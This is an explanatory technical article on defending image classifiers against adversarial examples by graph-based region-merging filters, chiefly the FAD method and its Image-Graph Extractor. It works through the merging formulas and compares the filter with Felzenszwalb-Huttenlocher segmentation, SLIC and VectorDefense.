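# Graph-based image preprocessing as a defence against adversarial examples

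## Adversarial examples and the idea of cleaning the image first

Graph-based image preprocessing defends an image classifier against images deliberately altered to make it fail. Before an image reaches the classifier, a filter treats it as a graph of pixels, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and passes the classifier a simpler image built from the groups. The most direct example is Filtering As a Defense (FAD), which Terzi, Carletti and Susto (2021) of the University of Padova presented in *Improving Robustness with Image Filtering*. Its appeal is that the filter can be placed in front of an existing classifier, whereas the most reliable known defence requires training the classifier on attacked images, which takes several times the usual computation.

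### What a classifier computes, and how it fails

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph h pixels high and w pixels wide holds 3 × h × w values (red, green and blue for each pixel), which programs usually scale to between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that takes these values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. Training adjusts the function's many parameters, written θ, to lower a loss, L, which is large when the score of the true label is low. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of weights across the image, add up the results, and repeat this over many layers, so that values in later layers depend on wider patches of the image. Two datasets are used very often: CIFAR-10, with photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat and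 truck, and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They shifted each pixel value by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The photograph looked the same, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

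Tiny changes to an image's values can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the image's n values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007 the score rises by about 10.5. Deep networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

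### The attacker's budget

If there were no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to label it a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they allow, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary geometric length. For example, if four values change by +0.01, −0.02, +0.02 and 0, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.02 and the ℓ2 norm is √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03.

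Different norms permit different kinds of attack. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the same limit applies to each of the image's 3,072 values. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead change only one pixel, turning it from black to white (three values each change by 1 on the 0–1 scale, and √3 is about 1.73). Terzi and colleagues mainly tested FAD with ℓ2 budgets, from 1 to 4 on CIFAR-10 and from 3 to 10 on ImageNet. For comparison, *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark of robust models, uses 0.5 in its ℓ2 track for CIFAR-10.

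### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find an adversarial example inside the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point near the original image x and repeats one update:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_B\left(x_k + \alpha\, g\right), \qquad g = \underset{\|u\|_p \le 1}{\arg\max}\; u^{\top}\nabla_{x_k} L(x_k, y)$$

Here x_k is the image after k steps, y is its true label, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each value in the image rises. Among all directions u of size at most 1 in the budget's norm p, g is the one that raises the loss fastest. For ℓ∞, g is the sign of each entry of the gradient, +1 or −1, and for ℓ2 it is the gradient divided by its length. B is the set of images within ε of the original. If a step leaves B, the projection Π_B moves the image back to the nearest point in B.

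Suppose ε is 8 and α is 2 on the 0–255 scale, and one value in the original image is 100. The random start might put it at 103. Three upward steps would take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection would bring 109 back to 108. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step of size ε, the fast gradient sign method, which is faster but weaker.

PGD owes its reputation to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments, and they did not rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

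### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a model classifies correctly with the defence switched on. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Both halves of that "stated" matter. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist PGD, in several ways with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

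| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, computed on the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a version with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. The bottom row shows why this matters for filters. An attacker who does not know about the defence computes the perturbation on an ordinary network and barely lowers the defended network's accuracy, while one with full access to the defended network cuts its accuracy nearly in half.

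A filter can also seem to protect a classifier better than it does. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter targets the classifier alone, and the filter may then happen to remove the perturbation. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and aimed at its weak points, so the attacker runs the filter too and looks for changes that survive it. Only adaptive attacks are a good test of security, because a defender cannot count on the filter staying secret.

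### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta, y;\theta)\right]$$

The inner part looks for the perturbation δ, within the allowed set S, that raises the loss most. PGD does this approximately. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on those perturbed images, averaged over the data distribution 𝒟. As the network changes, old adversarial examples stop being the worst ones, so training must keep generating new ones.

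Most of the computation in adversarial training comes from the attack steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training iteration with a 10-step attack at nine times that of a regular one. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out that the steps cannot run in parallel, even with more hardware, because each needs the perturbation from the step before. Judging by its timings, one pass through the training data takes about 13 seconds with 3 PGD steps and about 110 seconds with 40.

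Training on one-step attacks takes less compute than training on multi-step ones, but it is unreliable. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, a network trained this way learned to handle only that narrow set of examples and had no robustness against PGD. The problem has persisted despite several attempts to fix it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapses in half its runs without an added safeguard. With the safeguard, it reaches 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The only better method in the comparison takes several steps per image and needs several times more compute.

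The most robust adversarially trained models take an enormous amount of computation to train. The best model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained required 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels, it reaches 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. It still led the public leaderboard RobustBench in April 2026. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had already found that extra computation yields less improvement in adversarial training than in ordinary training, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would need roughly 10³⁰ operations.

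Adversarial training can be quick for small models. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), full PGD training of a small network on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, took 36.63 minutes, and a variant that selects which images to attack took 15.95. Saving half an hour is little reason to use a filter. The case for one is stronger when images are large, or when someone already has a big model and does not want to retrain it.

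Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and still found a substantial loss in clean accuracy.

Terzi and colleagues said they worked on the input to reduce computation. Others had already tried this with methods such as JPEG compression and total-variation smoothing. FAD does need some training because filtered images have different statistics from ordinary photographs, but a few passes of fine-tuning on filtered images, without adversarial examples, are enough.

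### An image as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. An image becomes a graph if every pixel is a node and edges join the pixels that touch. A 32 × 32 image then has 1,024 nodes. It has 1,984 edges if only horizontal and vertical neighbours count, and 3,906 if diagonal neighbours count too.

The graph starts as a copy of the pixel grid. The filter compares the colours at the two ends of each edge and merges nodes whose colours are close, so connected patches of similar pixels become regions. This produces a smaller region graph, with one node per region and an edge between any two regions that touch. Region filtering then replaces every pixel in a region with the region's mean colour. For example, if four grey pixels with values 100, 102, 98 and 104 form a region, they all become 101. In a photograph of a white dog on a lawn, the individual hairs and blades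 of grass disappear, but the boundary between dog and lawn remains if the two differ enough in colour.

### The texture hypothesis

Texture here means fine, repetitive variation across a surface, such as fur or gravel. Terzi and colleagues first examined adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 and noticed small, faint patterns scattered over the images, which they called "virtual edges". Convolutional layers add up values from neighbouring positions, and deeper layers draw on wider areas, so tiny patterns in the right places can reinforce one another as they pass through the network. The hypothesis behind FAD follows from this. It holds that attacks rely on fine texture while objects remain recognisable from their larger regions, so removing texture should hurt the attack more than the classifier.

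Attacks plausibly look like texture. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also list unstructured high-frequency noise among the known traits of adversarial perturbations, but they trace it to a different cause. In their account, a network stores more features than it has dimensions to hold them, so the features overlap and interfere, and an attacker can nudge many features whose small effects on the target add up. The perturbation looks like noise because those features are otherwise unrelated. Their experiments on small artificial networks support this account. More overlap made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training is associated with indirect signs of less overlap, and they say the field has no agreed explanation. If they are right,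 a filter may remove the usual noise but leave the underlying weakness in the network, which an attacker could exploit with a coarser pattern.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary networks rely on texture, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 77.9% of the network's matched the texture, while 95.9% of people's matched the shape. Another network in the study, restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images. Retraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its share of shape answers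 from 22% to 81%, so the architecture alone did not determine the preference for texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) added that architectures with better ImageNet accuracy were generally less biased towards texture.

This was the accepted view when FAD appeared, but it no longer looks secure. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that the "texture" in the hybrid images also contained colour and bits of shape, and that it covered the background as well as the object. They instead removed one cue at a time. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation and largely preserves edges, much as region filtering aims to do. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy on the filtered images. It kept 28% when they destroyed local shape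 by cutting the images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces.

This both helps and hurts the case for FAD. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy on smoothed images, without being retrained on them, is good evidence that objects remain recognisable when texture is lost. The figure is probably optimistic, since Burgert and colleagues mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and sorted them into only 16 broad categories. But if a network depends on local shape, an attacker can target small edges and parts, and a region filter is designed to keep edges. Neither study attacked its networks within a perturbation budget, so the results don't show which effect is larger.

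In the same experiments, smoothing away texture in clean images barely affected networks trained on everyday photographs but substantially reduced accuracy on all five sets of aerial and satellite images, where fields and residential areas differ mainly in surface pattern.

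## How region merging simplifies an image

FAD filters each image with the Image-Graph Extractor (IGE), which Terzi and colleagues modelled on zooming out of a picture. As someone zooms out, neighbouring pixels of similar colour blend into patches, and small details vanish before large shapes do. IGE imitates this by lowering a number r, the filter resolution, in steps from 1 (the original image) to a target r* between 0 and 1 that the user picks. The number of separately coloured regions falls, but the image's height and width in pixels stay the same.

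A run of the filter has six steps:

1. Give every pixel a label that identifies its region.
2. Build the region graph from the labels.
3. Lower r by a fixed step, Δr.
4. Merge neighbouring regions whose colours are close enough at this r.
5. Recompute the mean colour of each region.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until r reaches r*, then paint every pixel in its region's mean colour.

The filter does not learn from data, so it needs no training of its own. Carletti's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection and Computer Vision Applications* (2023), describes the same algorithm and adds details about how the team arrived at the algorithm's settings. Terzi and colleagues published a journal version of the paper in 2024.

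### From pixels to regions

The first step is connected-component labelling. *A new Direct Connected Component Labeling and Analysis Algorithm for GPUs* (Hennequin and Lacassagne, 2019) defines this as assigning a unique number to each connected component of a black-and-white image. For example, take a row of two black pixels followed by three white ones. Each pixel's label starts as its position, from 0 to 4. Each pixel then takes the lowest label among itself and touching pixels of the same colour, and this repeats until nothing changes. The final labels are 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, so the row has two components.

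IGE adapts a labelling algorithm that Playne and Hawick published in 2018 for graphics processors (GPUs), which can work on many pixels at once. Some versions of the algorithm count four neighbours per pixel, while others, such as the open-source program *CUDA CCL*, count eight by including diagonal neighbours. Terzi and colleagues assume eight when they discuss unfiltered images. The algorithm produces a label matrix, a grid the same size as the image that holds a region number for each pixel.

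Labelling a photograph also requires a test for when two pixels count as the same colour, and Terzi and colleagues do not give one. Carletti writes that the nodes of an unfiltered image are essentially the individual pixels, which suggests a strict test. A looser test could label a clear sky as a single region before merging begins, which would affect later merges because the merging rule depends on region size.

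A second routine reads the label matrix and writes the graph as a table, with one row for each pair of touching regions. Each row gives the two regions' numbers, the distance between their colours and the number of pixels where they touch.

Two regions count as neighbours if they touch at a single pixel, which Terzi and colleagues concede can cause poor merges. For example, if a thin grey outline separates a white cat from a white wall but has a one-pixel gap, the filter may merge the cat with the wall even though the rest of the outline is complete. Carletti thinks that tuning the required length of shared border could improve the filter significantly. The table already contains the length of each shared border, so the change would be easy to make.

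### The merging rule

Each region i has a size s_i, its number of pixels, and a colour c_i, the mean of its pixels. For two neighbours, IGE computes the distance d_c between their mean colours and then adjusts it for the sizes of the regions and the current resolution. The two regions merge if the adjusted distance, d_a, is below a threshold τ:

$$d_a(c_i, c_j;\, s_i, s_j, r) < \tau(d_0, r)$$

The constant d_0 is the smallest colour difference that counts as visible in the original image, at r = 1.

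Terzi and colleagues present IGE as a general scheme. Any formulas for d_a and τ will do, provided they meet three conditions, each with everything else held fixed:

- ∂τ/∂r < 0, or ∂d_a/∂r > 0, or both. As r falls, merging gets easier, so colours that are distinct up close blend from further away.
- ∂d_a/∂s_i > 0. Merging gets harder as a region grows, so a black dot on white paper vanishes before a black blot does.
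- ∂d_a/∂d_c > 0. Merging gets harder as the colours move apart, so faint boundaries go before strong ones.

### The published settings

For the colour distance, Terzi and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance. If the mean colours of two regions differ by u in red, v in green and w in blue, then

$$d_c = \sqrt{u^2 + v^2 + w^2}$$

With channel values between 0 and 1, the greatest possible distance is the one between black and white, √3 or about 1.73. For two greys, the distance is √3 times the difference in brightness. Tests with CIEDE2000, a formula that matches human colour perception more closely, revealed no significant difference.

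The adjusted distance multiplies d_c by a size factor:

$$d_a = d_c \cdot \left(1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\min\{s_i, s_j\} - \beta/r\right)}\right)^{-1/r}, \qquad \alpha = 0.04,\quad \beta = 10$$

The size factor always lies between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink the colour distance and make a merge easier. If both regions are large, the exponential term is close to zero and the factor is close to 1, so the merge depends almost entirely on colour. If the smaller region has exactly β/r pixels, the exponential term equals 1 and the factor is one half. At r = 1, that size is 10 pixels. As r falls, β/r grows, so larger regions count as small. The constant α, which is unrelated to the step size of PGD, sets how gradually the factor rises with size. At r = 1, the factor rises from 0.41 for one pixel to 0.73 for 35 pixels and 0.97 for 100.

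The formula uses only the smaller region's size, so the published choice does not strictly meet the second condition. If a one-pixel speck lies in a sky of 400 pixels, enlarging the sky to 4,000 pixels leaves d_a unchanged, but the condition requires d_a to rise. Terzi and colleagues suggest taking relative size into account as a refinement.

They tried two threshold functions, both with d_0 = 0.03:

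$$\text{T1:}\;\; \tau = \frac{d_0}{r} \qquad\qquad \text{T2:}\;\; \tau = d_0\,\frac{1-(r-r_m)}{r_m}, \quad r_m = 0.1$$

T1 and T2 both give a threshold of 0.03 at r = 1 and 0.30 at r = 0.1. Between these points, T2 rises linearly, by 0.03 for each 0.1 drop in r. T1 rises slowly at first, to 0.033 at r = 0.9, and then doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 as r drops from 0.2 to 0.1. Terzi and colleagues chose T2 because small changes in r can have a visible effect under T1 at low resolutions, although T1 also gave good results. The threshold for a given r depends on this choice. At r = 0.6 it is 0.15 under T2 but only 0.05 under T1, so the same r* would give a much milder filter under T1.

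Carletti says that these settings came from some trial and error and that a fuller set of experiments would certainly find better ones. Terzi and colleagues report that the quality of the results was stable across several size factors that met their conditions, but they give no figures for the alternatives.

### Why specks vanish first

At r = 0.6, the T2 threshold is 0.03 × (1 − 0.5)/0.1 = 0.15. A one-pixel region has a size factor of about 0.172, so it merges with a neighbour if their colour distance is below 0.15/0.172, or about 0.87, which is half the distance from black to white. Two 100-pixel regions have a factor of about 0.943 and merge only if their colours are less than about 0.159 apart.

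The same calculation at r = 1 gives a threshold of 0.03 and factors of 0.411 and 0.973. A single pixel then merges below 0.073 and the two large regions below 0.031. The limit for the single pixel is already 2.4 times looser than the one for large regions, and by r = 0.6 it is 5.5 times looser. This table gives the largest colour distance, to three decimals, at which two regions can merge under the published settings:

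| Resolution r | Threshold τ | Smaller region has 1 pixel | 10 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.295 | 0.228 | 0.093 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.496 | 0.367 | 0.126 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.870 | 0.604 | 0.159 |

A simple grey picture might have a sky of 400 pixels at brightness 0.80, a wall of 200 pixels at 0.70, and one stray pixel at 0.55 in the middle of the sky. In colour distance, the stray pixel is 0.43 from the sky and the wall is 0.17 from it. At r = 0.9 and r = 0.8 nothing merges. At r = 0.7 the limit for single pixels passes 0.43, so the stray pixel merges into the sky. The wall is still separate at r = 0.6, where the limit for regions of its size is 0.15. The filter therefore removes the stray pixel and keeps the boundary between sky and wall, even though the stray pixel is two and a half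 times as far from the sky in colour as the wall is. One more round, at r = 0.5, would raise the limit to 0.18 and merge the wall into the sky.

Terzi and colleagues illustrate the size rule with a black dot on a white background. Under their settings, and with steps of 0.1, a one-pixel dot remains after the round at r = 0.6 and disappears at r = 0.5. Dots of five or ten pixels disappear at r = 0.4. At that point the limit for any region of up to 17 pixels is above 1.73, so such a region merges with its neighbours whatever their colours.

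These sizes are pixel counts, and the paper gives a single α and β for all its datasets. A region of 17 pixels covers 1.7% of a CIFAR-10 image, which is large enough to be the head of a small bird, but only 0.03% of a 224 × 224 image. The same r* therefore erases details that take up a larger share of a small image.

### Mean colours and competing neighbours

After each merge, IGE recomputes the region's colour by averaging the original colours of all its pixels. If a region of three pixels at brightness 0.40 absorbs one pixel at 0.60, its new brightness is 0.45. The new colour and size can make further merges possible, but in the pseudocode these happen only in the next round, when r is lower.

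When a region could merge with several neighbours in the same round, the result can depend on which merges are made. Suppose three pixels in a row have brightness 0.42, 0.50 and 0.59. At r = 0.9 the colour distance limit is 0.166, so the middle pixel can merge with either neighbour, at distances of 0.14 and 0.16. If it merges with the left one, their mean brightness is 0.46, and the right pixel is then too far away to merge, at a colour distance of 0.23. Merging with the right one first excludes the left pixel for the same reason. If all three merge at once, the region contains two pixels with a colour distance of 0.29.

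Terzi and colleagues mention a simple remedy, picking the neighbour with the smallest adjusted distance, but note that it isn't the most computationally efficient. If a speck is smaller than all its neighbours, the size factor is the same for each of them, so the remedy picks the neighbour closest in colour. Their GPU code first finds the candidates for merging, then merges regions in a second pass. They do not say how the code settles ties and conflicts between candidates.

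A smaller step Δr also helps because the limits rise more slowly and fewer neighbours qualify at the same time, but halving the step doubles the number of rounds. Terzi and colleagues therefore used the largest step that kept the filtered images good enough, and Carletti adds that they judged this by looking at a few images. They used a step of 0.1 for their sample ImageNet pictures.

Some conflicts do not affect the final result. In the row of three pixels, the limit for single pixels rises to 0.295 at r = 0.8, so the pixel that stayed out joins in the next round and the final colour is the same either way. With larger regions, an early choice can have a lasting effect. If a region of 100 pixels merges into one of 1,000, the combined colour stays close to that of the larger region, and a third region that once matched the small one may never again be close enough in colour to merge.

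### Three rounds or four

Terzi and colleagues give the number of merging rounds as

$$N_r = \frac{1-r^*}{\Delta_r}$$

which comes to four for r* = 0.6 and a step of 0.1. Their pseudocode produces three. It lowers r to 0.9 before the first merge and continues only while r is strictly greater than r*, so it merges at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and stops when r reaches 0.6. The thesis repeats both the formula and the loop.

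A fourth round would have the loosest limits, so it can change the picture visibly. For example, in a small photograph of a dog, the eye might be four dark pixels at brightness 0.1, surrounded by fur at 0.5. The colour distance between them is 0.69. The limit for a four-pixel region is 0.45 at r = 0.7 and 0.77 at r = 0.6, so the eye is still visible after three rounds but merges into the fur in the fourth.

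Rounding errors make the outcome even less certain. In standard double-precision arithmetic, subtracting 0.1 from 1 four times gives 0.6000000000000001, which is greater than 0.6, so the loop would run the fourth round after all. Two programmers who follow the pseudocode could therefore build filters of different strength with the same setting, r* = 0.6.

### How many regions remain

Terzi and colleagues report roughly 150 to 1,000 regions per image at r* = 0.6. Carletti clarifies that this range describes the sample ImageNet pictures in one figure, not the whole dataset. If the images were 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, the average region would hold between 50 and 335 pixels. For CIFAR-10, Carletti compares IGE at resolution 0.5 with SLIC, a standard segmentation method, set to about 20 regions, or about 51 pixels per region.

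Terzi and colleagues suggest thinking of a filtered image with p regions as an image of √p × √p pixels. By that measure, their ImageNet examples are between 12 × 12 and 32 × 32 pixels. The comparison is loose because a thumbnail's pixels are evenly spaced, while IGE can use one region for an empty sky and dozens for a face, and its regions follow the outlines of objects. A filtered image therefore usually shows much more than a thumbnail with p pixels.

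The user cannot directly control the number of regions. The same r* leaves few regions in a plain image and many in a busy one, which is why Carletti says IGE is formally not a superpixel algorithm. He considers this an advantage because the filter keeps more regions where the image has more content. It also makes the filter's strength vary from image to image, and contrast added by an attacker can affect the number of regions.

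Filtering the image also produces the final region graph, with no extra computation. FAD does not use this graph because its classifier is an ordinary convolutional network that takes pixels. As future work, Terzi and colleagues propose classifying the graph directly, with added information such as the shape of each region.

### Extra smoothing for large images

For large images, Terzi and colleagues found it helpful to remove some texture before IGE starts. They look for a new image z that minimises

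$$L_{TV}(z) + L_{surf}(z) + \lambda \lVert x - z \rVert_2^2$$

where x is the original image. The last term keeps z close to x, and a larger λ means less smoothing. The first term, L_TV, is the total variation, which in its basic form adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Minimising it flattens small fluctuations.

The second term, the surface loss L_surf, counts how many times the colour changes between pixels, regardless of the size of the change. It is included because total variation can be low even in an image full of tiny changes. For example, a row of 100 pixels that alternates between 100 and 101 on the 0–255 scale has 99 changes of 1, for a total variation of 99. A row with a single sharp edge from 100 to 199 has the same total variation but only one change. The surface loss penalises the first row far more, which pushes the result towards an image with few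 edges and flat areas that IGE can easily merge.

A count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as two pixels differ, so it has no useful gradient for an optimiser to follow. Terzi and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^(−αx)), where x now stands for the change in colour. They use a large α (unrelated to the 0.04 above), which makes the curve steep enough to approximate the jump.

Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the value of λ, the value of this α, or the image size above which the extra smoothing becomes worthwhile. They also do not report whether the ImageNet tests of FAD included this smoothing. Anyone repeating those tests would need this information, because the smoothing is itself a second filter.

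### Running cost

Terzi and colleagues wrote IGE in C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, with a wrapper for calling it from Python. Even so, they say it is not ready for real-time use. They give no timings, so it is unclear how far it falls short.

The algorithm takes time partly because each round has to compare the regions at both ends of every edge, merge some of them and recompute the colours from the original pixels. Each round also depends on the regions produced by the previous one, so a GPU can process many pixels in parallel within a round but must run the rounds one after another. The optional smoothing also requires solving an optimisation problem for every image. Terzi and colleagues propose speeding up the process by using the GPU's threads more efficiently and designing merging rules that need fewer steps.

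Carletti gives computation as the reason for fine-tuning the ImageNet classifier on only 300 filtered training images per class, which is some indirect evidence of the computational burden.

The computation FAD requires also weakens the case for it as a less demanding alternative to adversarial training. FAD takes little computation to set up but has to filter every image it ever classifies, whereas adversarial training takes a lot of computation once and doesn't slow the finished network. The delay from filtering may be acceptable for sorting a photo archive overnight, but it is a serious obstacle for a camera in a moving car. For a busy online service, the filtering could eventually take more computation than the training it replaced.

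## Other segmentation methods used as defences

Several other defences segment images with older, general-purpose methods instead of IGE. The two standard methods are Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's 2004 graph method and SLIC, which divides an image into superpixels (small connected groups of similar pixels). Most of the defences below use regions to remove a perturbation, as FAD does, but one uses them only to detect an attack.

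### Growing regions from sorted edges

Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's algorithm also starts from the pixel graph. It weights each edge by the colour difference between its two pixels, sorts the edges from smallest weight to largest, and goes through them once. Whenever an edge joins two different regions, the algorithm tests whether to merge them.

The test compares the colour step between the two regions with the steps inside them. The internal difference of a region C, written Int(C), is the largest weight in its minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all its pixels at the lowest total weight. In other words, it is the largest step that nobody could avoid when walking from pixel to pixel across the region. For a single pixel it is 0. Two regions merge if the smallest weight between them, Dif, satisfies

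$$\mathrm{Dif}(C_1,C_2) \le \min\left(\mathrm{Int}(C_1)+\frac{k}{|C_1|},\; \mathrm{Int}(C_2)+\frac{k}{|C_2|}\right)$$

Here |C| is the number of pixels in the region and k is a constant the user picks. The term k/|C| gives small regions extra tolerance. Without it, a single pixel could merge only with a neighbour of exactly the same colour. Felzenszwalb's *Graph Based Image Segmentation* shows example results with k = 500 and a minimum region size of 50 pixels, and k = 1,000 and a minimum of 100. With k = 500 and colours on the 0–255 scale, a region of 100 pixels with an internal difference of 4 tolerates a step of 4 + 5 = 9. A region of 1,000 pixels with an internal difference of 6 tolerates 6.5, so the two merge only if the smallest step between them is at most 6.5.

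IGE's size factor depends on the smaller region, whereas Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's method uses the lower of the two regions' tolerances, which often belongs to the larger region. In the earlier example of a flat sky of 400 pixels at brightness 0.80 with one stray pixel at 0.55, the stray pixel's tolerance is 500, but the sky's is only 500/400, or 1.25. The step between them is about 110, so the pixel stays separate until a final clean-up merges every region below the minimum size into a neighbour.

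The clean-up does not remove larger, fainter marks. Suppose an attacker brightens a 100-pixel patch on a flat wall by the usual 8/255 in every channel. The colour step is about 13.9 on the 0–255 scale, but the limit for merging a patch of this size is 5, so the patch stays separate from the wall. It is also too big for a clean-up with a 50-pixel limit. IGE would merge the same patch into the wall at r = 0.9, because on the 0–1 scale the step is 0.054 and the limit for regions of 100 pixels is 0.062.

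Rougher regions can absorb pixels that differ more. For example, a gravel region with unavoidable steps of 30 has an internal difference of 30, so it keeps absorbing pixels that differ by that much. IGE, by contrast, applies the same colour limit to all regions of a given size.

The two methods also treat gradual shading differently, because IGE compares mean colours while Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's method uses only the smallest pixel difference between regions. If a row of 256 pixels brightens from black to white by one grey level per pixel, their method merges the whole row, and region filtering would then make it all mid-grey. A rule that compared mean colours and made one merge at a time would leave several bands.

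### Clustering by colour and position

SLIC has no merging rule. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, adapted it from k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns points to their nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. The user chooses roughly how many superpixels, K, to make from the image's N pixels. SLIC places K centres on a grid with spacing S = √(N/K) and nudges each one to the flattest spot in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which keeps it off edges and noisy pixels. Each pixel then joins the centre with the smallest distance

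$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m sets how much position counts. Ten rounds of assigning pixels and moving centres are enough for most images. A final pass reassigns any pixels that have ended up disconnected from their cluster.

For example, with S = 8 and the default m = 10, a pixel might lie 3 pixels from centre A with a colour difference of 12, and 6 pixels from centre B with a colour difference of 4. Its combined distances are 12.6 to A and 8.5 to B, so it joins B, the closer match in colour. With m = 40, the distances are 19.2 and 30.3, so it joins A. Raising m therefore turns ragged superpixels that follow outlines into compact ones that sometimes cut across them.

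SLIC compares each cluster centre only with pixels in the 2S × 2S square around it. This makes SLIC fast, but it also splits a large empty sky into many pieces, which IGE would merge into one. SLIC adds a lone speck to a nearby cluster however strongly the speck contrasts with its surroundings.

Achanta and colleagues compared the methods on 300 photographs in which people had drawn the outlines of objects. With about 500 superpixels per image, Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's method placed a boundary within two pixels of 84% of the drawn edges, and SLIC did so for 82%. SLIC's regions spilled less across the outlines. It segmented a 320 × 240 image in 0.36 seconds, compared with 1.08 seconds for Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's method, although the slower time included a search for suitable settings. All of these were ordinary photographs, so the comparison did not test edges that an attacker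 had altered.

### Redrawing an image from its outlines

*VectorDefense* (Kabilan, Morris and Nguyen, 2018) turns images into line drawings to remove perturbations. The paper uses MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. The defence first converts every pixel to black or white. The program Potrace then traces the boundaries between black and white, drops shapes of fewer than five pixels, fits polygons with as few sides as possible, and rounds these into smooth curves. The defence then draws the curves back onto the pixel grid and passes the result to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

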